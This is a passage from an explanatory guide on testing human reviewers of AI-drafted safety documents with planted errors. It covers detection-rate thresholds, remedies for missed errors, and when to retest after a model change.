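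Reviewers may learn the pattern of seeded errors, as some airport screeners do when a false threat looks artificial, and then look for those instead of real errors. The company should vary the timing, location and writer of the seeded errors, and never use one twice with the same team. To check whether reviewers could recognize them, it can also ask an experienced colleague to pick them out from a mixture of real and seeded errors.

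### When the detection rate is too low

The company should decide what detection rate is too low before it sees the result, and it should set the limit by the severity of the error. Missing a misspelled heading matters little, but for a tier 3 document, missing even one seeded error that could contribute to a death is a reason to act, whatever the overall percentage.

The company should first hold back unreleased documents that went through the same process and recheck recent ones it has already released, starting with the statements that could do the most harm.

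The company can then show reviewers the planted errors they missed. A reviewer who now sees the error at once probably had too little time or wasn't expecting one, so a smaller workload and occasional planted errors may help. A reviewer who still sees nothing wrong lacks the knowledge, and the company needs to train that person or find another. If most of the missed errors were omissions, the company should check whether reviewers are listing the required contents before they open the draft.

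Adding a second reviewer is often the quickest fix, provided the two tend to miss different errors. If each finds 65% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, the pair would still miss two or three in a draft with 20.

The company then has to test again with new seeds. An improvement from 26 to 32 out of 40 could be due to chance (p is about 0.13), so it would be safer to run another round before announcing that the problem is solved.

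### Retesting after a model change

None of these studies establishes how often to retest. A sensible rule is to run a seeded test before a new model's drafts go into live use and another about three months later. The company should do the same after a major change to the prompts, the document library or the review software.

The early test matters because a new model may make different errors, and reviewers don't catch all types equally well. An expert should first go slowly through a batch of the new model's drafts and record the errors, so that the seeded errors match them. Old seeds might test reviewers on mistakes the new model no longer makes.

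The later test is for the rare-target effect. If the new model makes fewer errors, reviewers may gradually stop expecting any and find a smaller share of those that remain. A test in the first week would miss this because reviewers would still expect as many errors as in the old drafts.

Between model changes, a few seeds in ordinary work can keep the measurement current. Five reviewers who each receive one seed per fortnight take 16 weeks to reach 40 seeds. That is too slow to catch a sudden drop, so a missed seed of the most serious kind should lead to an immediate check. Becker and colleagues describe an airport screening system that judges each screener's performance monthly. Screeners see far more bags in a month than an engineer sees accident analyses, so few safety teams could collect enough seeds to judge each reviewer that often.
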